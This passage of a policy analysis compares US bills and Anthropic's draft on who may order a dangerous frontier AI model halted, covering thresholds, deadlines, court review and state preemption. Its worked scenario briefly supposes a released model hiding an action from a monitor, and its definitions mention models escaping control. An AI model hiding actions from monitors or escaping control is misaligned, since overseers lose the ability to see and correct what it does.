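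A shutdown order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington. Meanwhile, the order would stay in force, and the company could be fined up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year of AI revenue for the smallest company the bill covers, which earns $500 million a year from AI.

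The bill covers companies that offer AI through a hosted or similar service. A company that only publishes a model's files seems to be exempt.

### Commerce, before an incident

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House that same month. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

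A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping with certain weapons, escaping control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something comparable to a serious crime. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the disaster to be close. The secretary could then halt a model because of a test result, without having to prove that the disaster has some minimum probability. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

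The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger could not wait. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have to decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary would also choose the hearing officer and rule on their own order.

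A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding on the current facts. Every order must include the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once they are met. Violating an order could bring fines of $10 million a day and, for people who do so wilfully, up to ten years in prison.

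No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. After that, the federal district court in Washington could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a test that gives the secretary a lot of discretion.

If the Act had been law in June 2026, Howard Lutnick could still have taken Anthropic's models offline the same evening. He would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was and how to fix it, if it could be fixed, and to send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But the halt lasted 18 days, well within the time limit for a provisional order. No judge would have reviewed it, and the public would have had no right to see the reasons, because the secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

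The Act would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop some improvised halts, but it might not have stopped Lutnick's, since he could still have used export controls by citing a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

The Act would do much less to prevent missed halts. A tester licensed under it would have to warn the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary would have no duty to reply. The bill would create an under secretary for AI security to bring technical knowledge to the department. The secretary would have to consult this official before making a finding, but could ignore the advice. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time. State attorneys general who signed up would receive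 testers' referrals, so someone outside the administration might at least know about a warning it had ignored.

### A judge, if Commerce asks

Anthropic would prefer that a judge decide whether to halt an AI model. In June 2026 it published a framework for regulating advanced AI that supported a government power to block dangerous releases, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill, based on that framework, that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

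Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Testers would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask the federal district court in Washington for an order. No other department or official could suspend a model.

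*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the testers. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, whatever the tester had found. The judge would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway when deciding whether the risk was real, but a list that includes only the harm of halting the model could still influence a close case.

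Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wanted courts to move quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of a substantial power, and he agreed that the bar should not be so high that the power was never used. He added that the draft would not replace export controls. If he is right, the bill might leave Commerce free to repeat what it did in June.

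Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a bill on the power to halt AI models with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Bot Mutiny reports that some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the government to do more to review models. A deal was close when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk relayed in *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power".

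### A new department, a waiting period and an independent body

Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Superintelligence Act would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence in the president's cabinet. A ban moves part of the decision to Congress, because no official has to conclude that superintelligence is too dangerous. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model was close enough to superintelligence to be banned, and that would apparently be the department's secretary, whom the president could fire. But the new department would not have the Commerce Department's duty to promote American industry.

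In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

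The waiting period is the most interesting of these ideas for anyone worried about missed halts, because it starts automatically. All the other proposals need an official to act, usually against a company's wishes. A president who wanted to help the company would have to shorten the wait openly. But somebody would have to define "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the rule by releasing its progress in small steps.

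None of the federal bills now under discussion gives an independent regulator the power to order a halt. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed something similar in September 2023. Their one-page framework would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an "independent oversight body" and get a licence from it. The body's staff would have been subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Such a body could stop a model by refusing a licence, but the framework did not explain how to protect the body from the president.

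Two years later, in September 2025, the same senators proposed giving this power to the executive. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Even if Congress created the body the senators first proposed, it probably could not protect the members from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

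| Law or bill | Who orders the halt | What must be true first | When a judge can first consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A halt is necessary and appropriate | After the decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident has occurred outside testing | After the order |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, except on constitutional claims |
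| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | One of three kinds of disaster is an imminent risk | Before the order |

### One dangerous model under three bills

Suppose a tester concludes on day 0 that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the risk is imminent. The developer disagrees and plans to release the model on day 14. Assume Commerce needs one day to issue an order under the FRONTIER Act, but a week to write a court petition under Anthropic's draft. For the AI Kill Switch Act, assume the released model hides an action from a monitor on day 20 and the developer notices that day. These events are invented, but the deadlines in the table come from the bills.

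| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The test result gives nobody the power to act | The tester finds the danger | The tester finds the danger |
| 3 | | Deadline for warning Commerce | Deadline for warning Commerce |
| 4 | | Commerce suspends the model | Commerce starts writing its case |
| 10 | | | Commerce goes to court |
| 14 | The developer releases the model | No release; last day to ask for a hearing | The developer releases the model unless the judge has already stopped it |
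| 20 | The model hides an action from a monitor | | |
| 35 | The developer's report is due, and Homeland Security orders a shutdown | | |
| 42 | Last day for Homeland Security to reconsider | | |
| 44 | | Hearing decision due; Commerce issues a final order, and the developer can sue | |
| 95 | Last day to ask a court for review | | |
| 134 | | The final order expires unless Commerce renews it | |

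The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that reliably stops the release, and only if the secretary wants to stop it. If Lutnick or a successor ignored the warning, the model would be released on day 14, as it is under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the halt on day 35 depends mostly on luck, because the event that allowed it was unrelated to weapons. By then the public has had the model for three weeks, so the halt would probably meet more opposition than one before release.

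Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome depends on whether the judge can rule in four days. Federal judges sometimes issue emergency orders within hours, but in this case the judge would have to assess evidence about biology without relying on the government's judgement. The Commerce Department would have a strong reason to file early with little evidence, which would give the judge a good reason to reject the case.

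Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could also go to court ten days sooner by asking for a hearing on day 4, because it would then get a decision by day 34. If Commerce never issued a final order, the suspension would expire on day 49, and no court would decide whether it had been lawful.

### Whether a judge should decide first

Anthropic's draft is the only federal text that gives the final decision on halting a model to officials the president cannot dismiss. Those officials are federal judges, who serve for life and usually have no reason to want a job at an AI company. This makes the draft the best of the bills on independence from politicians, but that independence is not enough by itself.

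But under the draft, a judge cannot act until the Commerce Department asks, so a president who opposes a halt can tell the department not to file. Because Commerce and the judge must both agree, the draft would lead to fewer wrongful halts but more failures to halt dangerous models than letting the commerce secretary decide alone.

Mowshowitz thinks the government has to take a model down first and debate the decision afterward, because a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He accepts that officials could abuse this power, and would let companies challenge an order in court quickly. His argument is strongest for an unreleased model, especially if its developer plans to publish the files, and weaker for one already running in hospitals, where a sudden halt can also do irreversible harm.

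Cimino compared the draft to workplace safety law, which seems to be a better model than the draft. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the labour secretary asks a district court to stop an imminent danger. The court can issue an order lasting up to five days before it hears from the employer. Mowshowitz points out that this is close to halting first and arguing later. A similar rule for AI would largely answer the objection that courts are too slow.

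Under the same law, if the labour secretary arbitrarily fails to ask for a halt order, the workers in danger can sue to make the secretary ask. Neither House bill includes such a remedy. An AI version would have to specify who could sue, since a model may endanger everyone. Congress could give the right to the tester who found the danger or to state attorneys general.

In American mines, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must immediately order miners out of the affected area, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. The decision is made by a civil servant who has seen the danger rather than a cabinet member whom the company may have lobbied. A similar law for AI would let a government tester suspend a model for a few days. But a tester can misread a result, and suspending a model with millions of users does more harm than clearing part of a mine.

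### Orders that expire

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must justify a halt again every 90 days, using current facts, or it expires. This protects companies from a halt that an official has forgotten or refuses to reconsider. The original finding may also be wrong within months, because testing continues and developers fix problems. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date, so a developer would have to persuade either the secretary who gave the order or an appeals court to lift the halt.

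But a halt that expires is also easier to abandon. When the 90 days run out, the model may return even if nothing about it has changed. A secretary who wants to help the developer can let the order lapse, avoiding the written explanation required to declare the model safe. The secretary would have to tell Congress about the lapse within seven days, but would not have to publish anything.

Each renewal also gives the developer another chance to lobby against the order. AmTrust stayed open for most of a year because politicians intervened once. A developer under a renewable order would have four such chances a year, some of them shortly before elections.

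Congress could keep most of the benefit with a small change requiring that, before any final order ends, the secretary publish a decision to renew it or let the model return. The secretary would then have to explain letting an order lapse as fully as lifting it. Letting provisional orders expire on a fixed date without explanation is easier to defend, because the secretary issues them before the evidence is complete.

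### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning public disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. It is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Illinois audits, which would start in 2028, might therefore never happen, although the Act would replace them with federal ones. Laws on child protection, and general laws that do not target AI developers, would still apply.

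Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today. That criticism is serious because the bill could then reduce the number of justified halts even if Commerce used its new power well.

The draft also fits badly with Anthropic's own framework, in which Anthropic (2026) argued for reading any limit on state power narrowly and leaving states free to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. After the criticism, the company admitted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards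 for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

States can reduce the risk that a dangerous model goes unhalted, because they add officials who can order a halt. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars without waiting for the federal government. If the president has told the Commerce Department not to halt a model, a state attorney general from the other party may be the only official both willing and able to act.

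Fifty extra decision-makers would also order more wrongful halts. If each state independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly halting a given safe model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40 per cent. A state can only halt a model inside its borders, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in June, and a developer might find it no easier to separate one state's users from another's. Congress could reduce the risk of wrongful halts by letting states ask a federal court for a halt instead of ordering one themselves.

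### The offices that would do the work

Halting a model requires officials who can interpret test results, but Congress has been more willing to grant powers than to create offices. The FRONTIER Act creates an under secretary for AI security in one line of its definitions, and the commerce secretary would appoint this person without Senate confirmation. The new office would have 180 days to write the rules for developers' safety plans, for licensing testers, and for deciding when a change to a model is large enough to need a new assessment.

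The bill gives the office no budget for this work. An earlier draft gave the work to CAISI, the government's testing centre, with $100 million a year and permission to pay technical experts more than normal civil servants earn. Those provisions were dropped when the work moved to the new under secretary, though Congress could restore them. Without them, the office would license testers whose work it could not check, and the commerce secretary would have little evidence beyond the tester's claims and the developer's reply.

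The under secretary could raise the amount of computing power that makes a model "frontier" but could not lower it. That is a mistake if training becomes more efficient, because a future model might be as dangerous as today's best with much less computing power, and section 8 would not cover it.

Anthropic's draft would be even more rigid. Hashim reports that testers could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects testers to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argues that a federal law that overrides many state laws should at least be able to change with the technology. The two problems make each other worse, because a judge who owes no deference to Commerce would be weighing evidence from testers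 nobody had approved.

The AI Kill Switch Act would assign its work to CISA, an existing agency, but CISA had lost about a third of its staff by mid-2025. The agency knows a great deal about attacks on computer networks but much less about how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability from its monitors. The bill would give CISA 90 days to define which companies and systems are covered, and would require it to update the definitions every year.
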